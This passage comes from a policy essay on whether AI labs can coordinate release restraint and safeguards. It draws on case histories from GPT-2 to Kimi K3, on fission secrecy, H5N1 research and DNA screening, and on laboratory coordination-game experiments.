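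A correct judgement can set off the same chain. Suppose five labs have protection at a level of 100 and one drops to 40. If the other four then follow OpenAI's rule and settle at 41, the lowest level is still 40, so nothing changes for an expert who would have used the least protected model anyway. But average protection falls from 88 to about 41, and ordinary users of the other four labs lose most of their protection. In the minimum-effort game, matching the lowest player was the best reply because extra effort protected nobody. That assumption is false for accidents and for people who would never have found the least protected model, so a lab that relies on it causes harm itself.

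Open weights make the loosening hard to reverse, because the rival can't withdraw the model later and the justification for weaker safeguards remains. They also make it easier for other labs to meet a demand for rigorous confirmation, since those labs can download the model and test its safeguards more thoroughly than they could with a hosted model. A lab could cite, for example, SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused none of its risky hacking and biology tasks. A rival could improve a hosted model, but even then OpenAI's clause doesn't commit OpenAI to restoring its own safeguards.

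A court might not accept the justification. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to that of a worker who was employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the same cancer. Each company could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. A lab that had removed its own safeguards would be in a particularly weak position, because it could hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

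## Five AI releases in which labs chose differently

Labs considered what others had released when deciding on their own releases long before they published safety frameworks. In each of the five cases in the table, one lab restricted a model and outsiders later obtained something comparable. The last case, a series of Chinese releases, takes up two rows.

| Restricted model | Announced | Comparable model that outsiders could download | Interval | What the more cautious lab did |
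|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size (OpenAI) | 14 February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, 22 August 2019 | 189 days | Published the weights on 5 November 2019 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 28 May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022, for approved researchers | 23 months | Had already opened hosted access to all developers in supported countries in November 2021 |
| DALL-E 2 (OpenAI) | 6 April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, 22 August 2022 | 138 days | Ended its waiting list on 28 September 2022 |
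| LLaMA (Meta) | 24 February 2023 | A leaked copy of LLaMA, 3 March 2023 | 7 days | Published Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | 130 days | Published a different open model, gpt-oss, in August 2025 |
| The closed model that Kimi K3 matched | Spring 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 95 days | OpenAI and Anthropic kept their best weights closed |

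### GPT-2 and its replicas

GPT-2 could continue a passage of text far more coherently than earlier programs. In February 2019 OpenAI published a small version with 124 million parameters and withheld the full one, which had 1.5 billion. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse and spam. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce it, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss how to release such models. It published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

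For six months other groups mostly went along with this. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had published a full-size copy. Shevlane gives some of their reasons in *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis based partly on interviews with people involved. The Israeli company AI21 thought the danger was exaggerated but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it. Nvidia trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 but didn't release the weights. According to an OpenAI employee, it wanted to avoid bad publicity. Shevlane adds that a company's management can block a release, and that companies employ people whose job is to consider the risks.

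In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany with no managers to answer to, announced that he had built his own GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. The work took around 200 hours and about $43,000 worth of computing time, which Google gave him for free. OpenAI's head of policy called him to explain how propagandists might use the model, but Leahy still leaned towards release. He changed his mind after talking to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety group, who thought that GPT-2 itself would do little harm but that labs should get used to being cautious before more dangerous models arrived. Leahy did not want to be remembered as the first person to break that norm.

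Two graduate students at Brown University did publish a full-size model, OpenGPT-2, on 22 August. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated in *OpenGPT-2* that training it cost about $50,000. They argued that OpenAI's delay relied on GPT-2 being hard to copy, which it wasn't, and that such models were also the best tool for countering machine-written text. The students had emailed technical questions to GPT-2's developers and got no reply. They did not discuss their plans with OpenAI's policy team, so the team had no chance to argue with them as it had with Leahy.

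Google supplied their computing time too. Shevlane attributes this to Google's competition with Nvidia, since a popular model that was easiest to train on Google's chips advertised them. Google's cloud team worried about publicity and asked the students to release the model quietly. OpenAI's plan therefore depended not only on rival researchers but also on a hardware supplier that stood to gain from replication.

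In September, Salesforce published CTRL, a slightly larger model that let users choose the style of the text. Later that month, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released the largest version of Grover, a model for generating and detecting fake news, which they had withheld since May. They reasoned that one more large model would do little harm when several were already public. Labs later wrote this marginal-risk argument into their policies.

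When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November, it wrote that it had kept to its original plan even though others had released larger models since August. An employee told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision. Both accounts may be true. Two days before OpenGPT-2 appeared, OpenAI had said it expected to release the full model within a few months. It also had a reason that did not depend on other developers, because the full model's text seemed only slightly more credible than that of the version already public. People surveyed by researchers at Cornell gave the two versions credibility scores of 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10. The version before those had scored 6.07, so the previous gain was more than three times as large.

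OpenAI and four outside research groups used the nine months to study misuse, bias and detection. OpenAI built a detector that recognised GPT-2's text about 95% of the time. If 100 out of 10,000 posts were machine-written and the detector were equally accurate on human text, it would catch 95 of the 100 but also wrongly flag 495 human-written posts. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate, so the delay had not produced a reliable defence.

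It is unclear how much misuse of GPT-2 there was to prevent. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, found people discussing misuse on public forums but no clear cases of it. They thought press coverage of GPT-2 had prompted much of the discussion, which had declined by May. But they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

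### GPT-3 and the cost of copying

GPT-3 was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. From June 2020, OpenAI let selected developers use it through OpenAI's servers, rather than publishing the weights in stages as it had with GPT-2. Shevlane reports that this service began as an internal research tool, which staff then realised might be good enough to sell. Closed access therefore suited OpenAI commercially and also made misuse easier to control.

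Open copies took much longer this time. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, traces how GPT-3 and eight similar models spread. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3 but did not publish a paper about it for another year. The first successful replication of GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, which arrived after 23 months and was available only to researchers Meta approved.

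Cottier concludes that the main obstacle was the price of computing power, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train such large models. He estimates that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts, and that Meta spent about $6 million on OPT-175B. Copying had become cheaper because chips had improved and other developers had published their tools and methods.

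This time Leahy favored release, because he thought safety researchers needed an open GPT-3 to study. He helped lead EleutherAI, a volunteer group trying to build one. Google could not spare enough chips. A former Bitcoin-mining company offered to provide more, but a global shortage delayed its orders. By February 2022 the group had published a model about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

The idea behind GPT-3 spread even though OpenAI kept the model's weights closed. Cottier argues that Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers, and lacked only the insight that such a model would be so useful. He estimates that without OpenAI's papers, another lab would have taken about six months to discover this, with a range of one to eighteen months.

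OpenAI seems to have known that its GPT-3 paper could help rivals. An employee told Shevlane that the company had delayed the paper and deliberately made it long and dull. Cottier puts the delay at about four months. GPT-3 became famous anyway after early customers began sharing demonstrations online in July 2020.

On 18 November 2021 OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list for GPT-3, crediting its progress with safeguards. OPT-175B came out more than five months later, so no open equivalent had forced the decision. Competition may still have played a part, because AI21 had offered a hosted model of similar size since August. OpenAI had also learned from watching its customers, and wrote in a review of the service's first two years that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most.

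### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

DALL-E 2 made pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI worried about fake images of real people and about violent and sexual content, so in April 2022 it gave access to only 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) reports that the company first added up to 1,000 people a week, then added more than a million people after a paid version began in July. When it opened sign-up to everyone in September, 1.5 million people were making more than two million images a day.

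Stability AI, a startup in London, had meanwhile released Stable Diffusion. It had also planned a staged release, with a hosted version before the weights, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared. According to the company's chief executive, training had cost about $600,000, a small fraction of what Meta spent on OPT-175B. The low cost helps explain why an open rival to DALL-E 2 appeared less than five months after it.

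OpenAI ended its waiting list 37 days after Stability published the weights for Stable Diffusion. That release may have brought the date forward, but OpenAI was already moving toward ending the list. It had been admitting people faster and faster since the spring, and had begun inviting the first million a month before Stable Diffusion came out. OpenAI said it could end the list because of stronger filters, which it had improved by watching early users.

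OpenAI also kept its filters on, while anyone running Stable Diffusion could switch that model's filter off. Serious harm followed in this case. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported finding thousands of AI-generated images of child sexual abuse on a single dark-web forum. It warned that offenders could download everything they needed and work offline, where nobody could detect them. DALL-E 2's filters could not stop people who did this, but they still limited what DALL-E 2's 1.5 million users could make.

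### Llama, from research licence to open release

Meta released its first LLaMA models, in four sizes of up to 65 billion parameters, under a research licence that allowed only non-commercial use. Meta said one reason for the restriction was to prevent misuse. A week after the announcement, the models leaked when someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. The leaked files were the model itself, so no rival lab had to build an equivalent.

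Meta asked websites to remove leaked copies and kept its research licence in place. Other organisations soon released large models, including Falcon-40B, which a government-backed institute in Abu Dhabi published in May. In July Meta released Llama 2 with a licence that let most companies use it commercially. More than 350 people had tried to get harmful output from it before the release. Meta was still cautious after the leak, and held back one of the four sizes because it had not had time to test it enough.

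Meta had published the weights of many earlier models and had commercial reasons to spread its technology, so it might have released Llama 2's weights even if nobody had leaked LLaMA. But Meta did learn from the leak how much outsiders would do with the weights, since programmers had the smaller versions running on laptops within weeks.

Meta's closed competitors did not follow it. OpenAI announced GPT-4 eleven days after the leak and would not disclose even the model's size, citing competition and safety. In May a Google engineer warned in an internal memo, which also leaked, that open models were catching up and that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage. Google nevertheless kept the weights of its best models closed.

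### From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that worked through a problem at length before answering. Customers could see only a summary of its reasoning. OpenAI hid the full reasoning because it wanted to monitor it without training the model to make it presentable, and because it did not want to help competitors. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open model that reasoned in a similar way, displayed its full reasoning and came with a licence that let others train on its answers. DeepSeek itself used about 800,000 examples to teach much smaller models to reason, the smallest of which could run on a laptop. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the answers of OpenAI's models. If so, OpenAI had shortened its own lead by selling access to them.

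Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote a week later that the company would "pull up some releases" in response. He also said he thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models, though not all his colleagues agreed. This is unusually direct evidence that a permissive rival changed another lab's plans, but not every later release was a response. Altman had already announced in December that o3-mini, the new reasoning model OpenAI released eleven days after R1, would come out around the end of January.

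OpenAI postponed its open model twice before publishing it in August 2025. It announced the second delay on 11 July, the same day Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2, and said it needed to run more safety tests. A few weeks later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that his company would have to be careful about which models it opened. Meta was the American company best known for open weights, and it was becoming more guarded while Chinese labs were releasing more.

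Anthropic responded to R1 by arguing for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China. This was a way to slow rivals instead of accepting their pace and adopting a looser release policy.

When Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July 2026, the leading American labs were already withholding weights and, in some cases, entire models. None of them responded by opening its best model, not even OpenAI and Google, which signed an open letter defending open weights that month. In August OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, and Anthropic kept its Model 2 internal. These decisions suggest that a permissive release does not always make other labs more permissive.

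### Equal scores and equal usefulness

Leahy's model had as many parameters as GPT-2, and he had used at least as much hardware, but he reported in his *Addendum* that it was much worse at predicting text. On three standard tests, where lower scores are better, GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, while his model scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. He doubted that it was even as dangerous as the small version OpenAI had published in February. A usable full-size copy of GPT-2 appeared two months after the June announcement, so OpenAI's head start lasted longer than the announcement had suggested.

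With GPT-3, the interval depends on who has to be able to use the equivalent, and how good it has to be.

| What counts as matching GPT-3 | Model | Months after GPT-3's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Another lab has a better model | Gopher | 7 |
| Approved researchers can download one about as good | OPT-175B | 23 |
| Anyone can download one of about the same size | BLOOM | 25 |
| Anyone can find a copy of one that beats it on most tests | LLaMA, after the leak | 33 |

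OPT-175B was about 2% less accurate than the 2020 version of GPT-3 on average over 14 tests, and Cottier counted the two models as equally good. But by 2022 OpenAI's customers were using newer versions that the company had trained to follow instructions, and these were much easier to work with.

Running an open model also took skill. Cottier estimates that someone with their own copy of BLOOM could generate 150 million words in a day for $240 of computing, compared with $4,000 through OpenAI's service. But setting it up would take an excellent computer science graduate about three months. If those three months cost $30,000, the open model would pay for itself after eight such days, or 1.2 billion words. A large spam operation might generate that much text, but most people would generate far less, so the hosted model was cheaper and easier for them.

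Fine-tuning narrowed this gap, though less than it first seemed. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford spent under $600 turning the smallest LLaMA into a chatbot, Alpaca, by training it on answers from one of OpenAI's models. In a small blind comparison, people liked Alpaca's answers about as much as the OpenAI model's. Later that year researchers at Berkeley found that such imitations copied a stronger model's style much better than its accuracy. An imitation may therefore be good enough for writing spam, but not for chemistry, where the answers have to be right.

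DeepSeek-R1 came closer to matching o1. In DeepSeek's own tests, it solved 79.8% of the problems from a hard mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for the full version of o1, but scored lower on graduate-level science questions, with 71.5% to o1's 75.7%. The full R1 had 671 billion parameters and needed a server with several expensive chips. The versions that ran on ordinary computers were weaker, so in January 2025 someone with a laptop could download and run a reasoning model, but not one as good as o1.

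### What the permissive releases decided

In each case, whoever first published weights decided when outsiders could download a comparable model, as the weakest-link rule predicts. Often this was not a rival frontier lab. In the early cases, it was two Brown students, a startup and an anonymous leaker. An agreement among the largest labs in 2019 would not have covered the students, although a condition on Google's free computing time might have. High training costs later reduced the number of people who could build an equivalent, but did not prevent leaks.

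These cases probably make restraint look less effective than it is, because a withheld model becomes well known when someone else releases a copy. Shevlane also found several models that large companies quietly withheld around the time of GPT-2. Google did not release a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot, Microsoft withheld the weights of a 17-billion-parameter language model, and Facebook withheld a poker program that could have helped people cheat online. Nobody has counted how many such models never had a public equivalent, so we can't tell from these five cases how often restraint fails.

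There is also no record of what would have happened if the cautious labs had released at once. If the replicas would have appeared on the same dates anyway, OpenAI's delay kept a full-size GPT-2 from the public for 189 days. But Leahy told Shevlane that copying the model was attractive partly because of the mystery around it. If the secrecy made some copies appear sooner, the delay gained less than 189 days. And without the example of GPT-2, some of the groups that waited might have published sooner.

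The harms are also hard to compare. OpenAI found little misuse of GPT-2 before or after the replicas appeared. The model may have been too weak to be worth misusing, the delay may have helped, or the worst users may have gone undetected. There is no reliable estimate of how much harm the open weights of LLaMA and DeepSeek-R1 caused, let alone how much keeping them closed would have prevented. The images made with open tools such as Stable Diffusion are the clearest case of harm, but nobody knows how many of them a later release would have prevented.

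Jack Clark, who worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, has come to see timing as the main difficulty. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes his comparison with financial markets, where an investor can be right about what will happen but has little chance of predicting when. By 2024, anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for about $20. If machine-written propaganda would only become a serious problem years after 2019, a nine-month delay could have done little to prevent it, even if every other lab and student had waited too.

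## Withheld research in nuclear physics, virology and DNA synthesis

Scientists and manufacturers outside AI have also tried to withhold things that any one of them could release. Physicists tried to withhold research on nuclear fission in 1939, and virologists tried to do the same with research on an altered bird flu in 2012. Companies that make DNA to order still refuse dangerous orders.

### Nuclear fission in 1939

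In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus and release energy. If each split also freed more than one neutron, they could split more nuclei, and the chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York who had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, wanted to keep German scientists from learning whether uranium released these extra neutrons.

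The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), uses letters, telegrams and interviews to reconstruct what followed. In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a strong group in Paris, that a cable might follow if American physicists agreed on secrecy. No cable came for weeks. Two days after Szilard's letter, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot about his own fission work and didn't mention secrecy. In March Joliot's group published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

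Fermi's first response to the idea of secrecy had been "Nuts!", but he had agreed to follow the majority and asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay Columbia's papers. Once the French had published, he thought there was nothing left to protect. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would show whether a chain reaction was possible. He also thought Joliot would have to agree to secrecy if the Americans stayed silent, because they could read his results but he couldn't read theirs.

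The weakest-link rule applied to each finding separately. One group's paper was enough to make a result public, but it did not reveal later results.

On 31 March Szilard and his friends cabled Paris to propose that laboratories send their papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but that the journals not print them until it was safe. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. The plan resembled coordinated vulnerability disclosure, but without a deadline for publication. Leading British physicists supported it, Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts, and a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate. Joliot replied that his opinion was "to publish now".

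Joliot's group had several reasons for publishing. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and the group thought copies would reach Germany anyway. They feared that anyone who published first would get the credit, and with it the money to develop nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep such an unusual agreement when, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia backed it. A news service's false report that the Washington group had already announced the same discovery seemed to confirm that the secret was leaking. The official American history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), attributes their decision to a different leak, a letter that *Physical Review* printed because its author had sent it in before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

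Some of these reasons would have led Joliot to publish regardless of what the others did. But his doubts that the others would stay silent fit an assurance game, and they were exaggerated. The French believed that physicists everywhere were working on the question, when only Columbia was doing a similar experiment. Imagining so many rivals made Joliot less confident that all of them would withhold their results.

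George Pegram, the physicist who had the final say at Columbia, made a similar mistake. He heard that a colleague in Illinois already knew the results, took this as a sign that they were no longer secret, and let the papers go to print. Szilard later recalled telling the colleague himself, under a promise of secrecy.

On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. It prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries began official research.

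### The American arrangement of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans mostly carried on. Szilard withheld his calculations for a nuclear reactor and persuaded a few colleagues to do the same with their work. One of them, Louis Turner of Princeton, had predicted that a reactor would produce a new element suitable for fission. That element was plutonium, which the United States used in the Nagasaki bomb.

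In June 1940, two physicists at Berkeley published the discovery of neptunium, a step on the way to plutonium. They had not seen the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, win support for a scheme he had just begun. Journal editors would send him any paper they had doubts about publishing, and he would circulate it to a small committee, which would advise whether to print it. Smyth describes the scheme as purely voluntary and very successful.

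Breit needed the cooperation of a few editors, whereas Szilard had needed that of every physicist who might make a discovery. Nearly all important American physics papers went through one editor, John Tate of *Physical Review*. Breit also made it easier for authors to withhold their papers by promising that they would eventually appear with the original dates. Szilard had suggested going further and paying young physicists extra, since they had not yet established reputations. The war had also changed people's minds. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

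The committee's work dwindled because most physicists joined war projects and had little left to submit. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), the historian of nuclear secrecy describes how physicists' self-censorship grew into review by journals, then civilian government secrecy and finally military secrecy. The people who set up the early stages expected them to be temporary. In August 1945 the government published much of the science in Smyth's report, partly to make clear what had to stay secret.

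### Whether the secrecy made a difference

The best-known withheld result was a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940, Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite, a form of carbon, might work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but he complied when Pegram asked.

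German physicists later rejected graphite and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart argues that they had wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, and that publishing the American figure might have changed the course of the war.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) rejects the usual story that Germany blundered over graphite. Park, Herzele and Koeth recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data and found that the best German graphite absorbed nearly twice as many neutrons as the graphite in Fermi's first working reactor. The difference came from impurities, mainly boron. A German physicist had found the boron by April 1941, and army reviewers acknowledged it in February 1942 but judged purer graphite practically impossible to make. The Americans had an unusually pure raw material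 from a Pennsylvania oil company. Germany had no equivalent, and its steelmakers were short of the coke used to make graphite.

If Park and colleagues are right, the Germans would have learned from Fermi's figure that pure carbon works, but not where to get any. It might still have led them to look for a way to purify carbon in 1940, before the shortages became so severe. The figure was close to the modern value, but Park and colleagues think this was almost certainly the lucky result of experimental errors.

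Katja Grace was similarly cautious in her study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusion that his efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much because the project was far behind for other reasons.

Some of the secrets also got out without helping anyone. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Soviet scientists openly published work on graphite and heavy water as moderators, and that countries that could have used it seem not to have noticed. Soviet physicists overlooked the Berkeley paper on neptunium for three years, until their spies drew attention to plutonium. A published result may therefore do little harm until somebody recognises its importance.

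Withholding research also revealed information. In 1940 the Soviets noticed that the names of prominent scientists had vanished from the journals and inferred that America was working on a bomb. After the war they compared two versions of Smyth's report, found that the second lacked a sentence about a problem with reactors, and realised that the problem must be important. Anthropic and OpenAI took a comparable risk in December 2026 by announcing that they had found cryptographic weaknesses they would not describe.

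### The H5N1 papers

By 2011, the H5N1 bird flu had killed over half of the relatively few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. That year, Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Both teams wanted to understand how a pandemic might start, and they submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

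That December an American advisory board on biosecurity unanimously recommended that neither paper appear in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. It feared that someone could use the details to make a weapon. Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012) reports that the government asked both journals to print only the main conclusions. The board's advice was not binding, but the journals held the papers while the discussion went on.

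In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind. They did so partly because they worried that governments would stop the research, as Fouchier acknowledges in CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*. NIH (2012), the US medical research agency that had funded both studies, praised the pause and said that it and other American agencies would abide by it.

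Pausing the experiments depended less on unanimity than withholding the papers did. A method is public once one journal prints it, so withholding was a weakest-link good, which works only if every journal takes part. With experiments, each laboratory adds its own chance of an accident. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 0.5% chance a year of letting a virus escape, which makes the chance of at least one escape about 4.9%. If nine of them pause and one refuses, that chance falls to 0.5%, so a pause can remove most of the risk without being unanimous.

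In March 2012 the board looked at revised versions of the papers and reversed its advice. It was unanimous about Kawaoka's paper, but six of its eighteen members still opposed printing certain details of Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Months later, board member Michael Osterholm was still worried, and he thought scientists had not explored every way of giving the details only to people who needed them. The journals had no equivalent of restricted access, so in practice they could give the details either to everyone or to almost nobody.

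The pause lasted a year. In October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that researchers should resume once their own governments and institutions approved. Governments disagreed on what was safe. Canada required its highest level of containment for such viruses, Dutch advisers accepted a lower one, and the United States was still writing its rules.

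CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reports that forty scientists who had signed up to the pause declared it over on 23 January 2013, on the grounds that some countries had met its aims and others were close. Fouchier said they had not waited for the United States because nobody knew how long it would take. He planned to restart within weeks the part of his work that NIH did not fund. Kawaoka had to wait for the American rules, so the funder's restriction on his work outlasted the voluntary pause.

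Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision to end the pause "premature and irresponsible" because nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits. The researchers whose work had stopped also decided when it would resume. That probably made them more willing to pause, since they weren't giving up control to anyone else, but it also let them end the pause over the objections of outsiders.

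### Screening orders for DNA

A biologist who needs a piece of DNA can order it by sending its sequence to a company. Nearly all orders are harmless, but a few could help someone build a dangerous virus. In 2009 five large manufacturers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members agree to screen their orders.

The consortium's members compare each gene a customer orders with a database of regulated pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a worrying match, a specialist looks at it. Members also check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA, and they keep records that investigators could use. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

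Companies outside the consortium set their own screening policies within national law. Some screen as carefully as members do, and others screen little or not at all. Screening is a weakest-link good when buyers know which companies are careless, because they can order from those companies regardless of the consortium's 80% share of capacity. That share matters a lot when buyers don't know. If half of the people seeking dangerous DNA knew where to go and the rest chose a company in proportion to its capacity, members would receive 40% of the dangerous orders.

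DNA synthesis companies can fail to recognize dangerous orders. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's knowledge, placed disguised orders for parts of the virus behind the 1918 flu pandemic. Of the 38 companies they tried, 36 sent the DNA. A DNA company's written policy, like an AI lab's, may be a poor guide to what a determined customer can obtain.

At the start of 2026, screening DNA synthesis orders was mostly voluntary. The American government had issued guidance since 2010, but companies did not have to follow it. A 2024 framework would have required federally funded scientists to buy only from companies that screen. An executive order in May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace it, and they missed the deadline. British guidance from 2024 was also voluntary. The European Commission had proposed binding rules in December 2025, but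 these still needed approval from the European Parliament and national governments.

Voluntary screening has lasted since 2009 mainly because it costs members little. They turn away very few orders, and a company that supplied an attacker could be ruined. But the arrangement is becoming somewhat harder to sustain. As DNA gets cheaper, the time specialists spend reviewing orders makes up more of the price, which gives careless companies a larger advantage. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on the premises, and that DNA is screened only if the manufacturer has built screening into the machine.

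### How AI labs differ

| What people withheld | Who could break the restraint | What they would gain | How others would find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results, 1939 | Two groups at first | Credit and research money | By reading the paper |
| American fission papers, 1940 | Any journal editor | Very little | By reading the paper |
| H5N1 experiments, 2012 | Any laboratory with the skills | Results, and grants that depend on them | Perhaps only when a paper appeared |
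| Dangerous DNA | Any manufacturer | Lower costs and a few more sales | From test orders, or after an attack |
| A frontier AI model | Any lab that catches up | A large share of the market | At once if it publishes the weights |

Having few actors does not guarantee success, since the 1939 attempt failed with only two main groups involved. Breit succeeded by working through journal editors, whom every author depended on. AI has no close equivalent. A lab that Hugging Face turned away could post its files somewhere else. Suppliers of computing power have more influence, as Google had over the students who copied GPT-2, but some of these suppliers are frontier labs themselves.

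The largest difference between these fields and AI is the commercial reward. A physicist whose paper appeared five years late could still get credit for the discovery, but an AI model released five years late would be worthless, so a promise of later publication can't compensate a lab for waiting. DNA manufacturers that screen orders give up a tiny part of their sales. A lab that puts filters on a model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, does something similar, but a lab that withholds the whole model gives up far more. The record of DNA screening is therefore better evidence that rival labs could agree on filters than that they could agree to delay releases.

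A breach is easy to see when a lab publishes weights, but weak filters on a hosted model can go unnoticed, as can careless screening at a DNA company. Other labs can't undo a breach they see, but they can respond to it later, as Szilard wanted to do by keeping Columbia's results from Joliot. His plan relied on Joliot needing those results. Similarly, withholding a model puts pressure on a permissive rival only if the rival can't learn as much from another lab's public model.

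## Matching commitments and agreements among labs

Economists can use laboratory games to test the kind of question that the 1939 fission dispute leaves open, such as whether Joliot would have kept quiet if he had trusted the Americans more. Volunteers play for money, and the experimenter changes one rule at a time.

### How people behave in weakest-link experiments

Theory predicts the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1987) tested this under both rules and under summation. The results strongly confirmed the theory when players moved in turn, but players who chose at the same time got only part of the way to the theoretical ideal.

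When members of a large group choose simultaneously, they can all end up much worse off than they needed to be. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had groups of 14 to 16 students play the minimum-effort game for ten rounds, choosing an effort from 1 to 7. In each round a student received 60 cents, plus 20 cents for every unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for every unit of their own. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned 70 cents. Few students chose 1 in the first round, but by the tenth round most did, and it was the lowest choice in every group.

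Most students who played repeatedly with one fixed partner reached 7. The contrast roughly fits the earlier prediction that groups reach high effort only if *a* > *n* × *b*. Here *a* is 20 and *b* is 10, so a group of 14 is far from meeting the condition. For a pair, the two sides are equal, so the condition favours neither outcome.

Researchers later found ways to keep larger groups from falling to low effort. In 2006 Roberto Weber started with pairs and added one player at a time, showing each newcomer what the group had done so far. Some of his groups still made a high effort at twelve players, while groups that started with twelve fell to low effort. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2016) let players choose whom to play with. Players who made a high effort refused to play with those who made a low one, and the excluded players raised their effort to get back in. Even large groups then reached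 the highest effort level.

Exclusion works in that game because an excluded player no longer harms the others. A permissive lab can still do harm after other labs exclude it, because its published model reaches everyone. Labs can exclude a rival only from something else it wants, such as early warnings about attacks. Gradual growth is easier for labs to copy. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their cryptographic findings together, and any third lab that made the same discovery would know that both had done so.

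### Known and unknown thresholds

The students in these games knew exactly how much effort was best, but labs don't know how much caution is enough. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (*One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, 2024) tested what happens under that kind of uncertainty with 580 students in Vienna, in groups of ten.

Each student had 20 tokens to keep or contribute. Contributing cost €0.10 for each of the first ten tokens and €0.50 for each one after that, and each contributed token paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group missed a threshold, everyone lost €15. The weakest-link rule required every member to reach the threshold, while the summation rule required only that the group's total reach it. Some groups knew the threshold, while others knew only a range.

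| | Known threshold | Narrow range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link: each member's contribution | 15 | 14 to 16 | 10 to 20 |
| Summation: the group's total | 150 | 140 to 160 | 100 to 200 |

The students played once without communicating and did not learn the result. The experimenters then reshuffled the groups. Before playing again, each student proposed a total for the group and made a nonbinding pledge of their own contribution, which everyone in the group could see.

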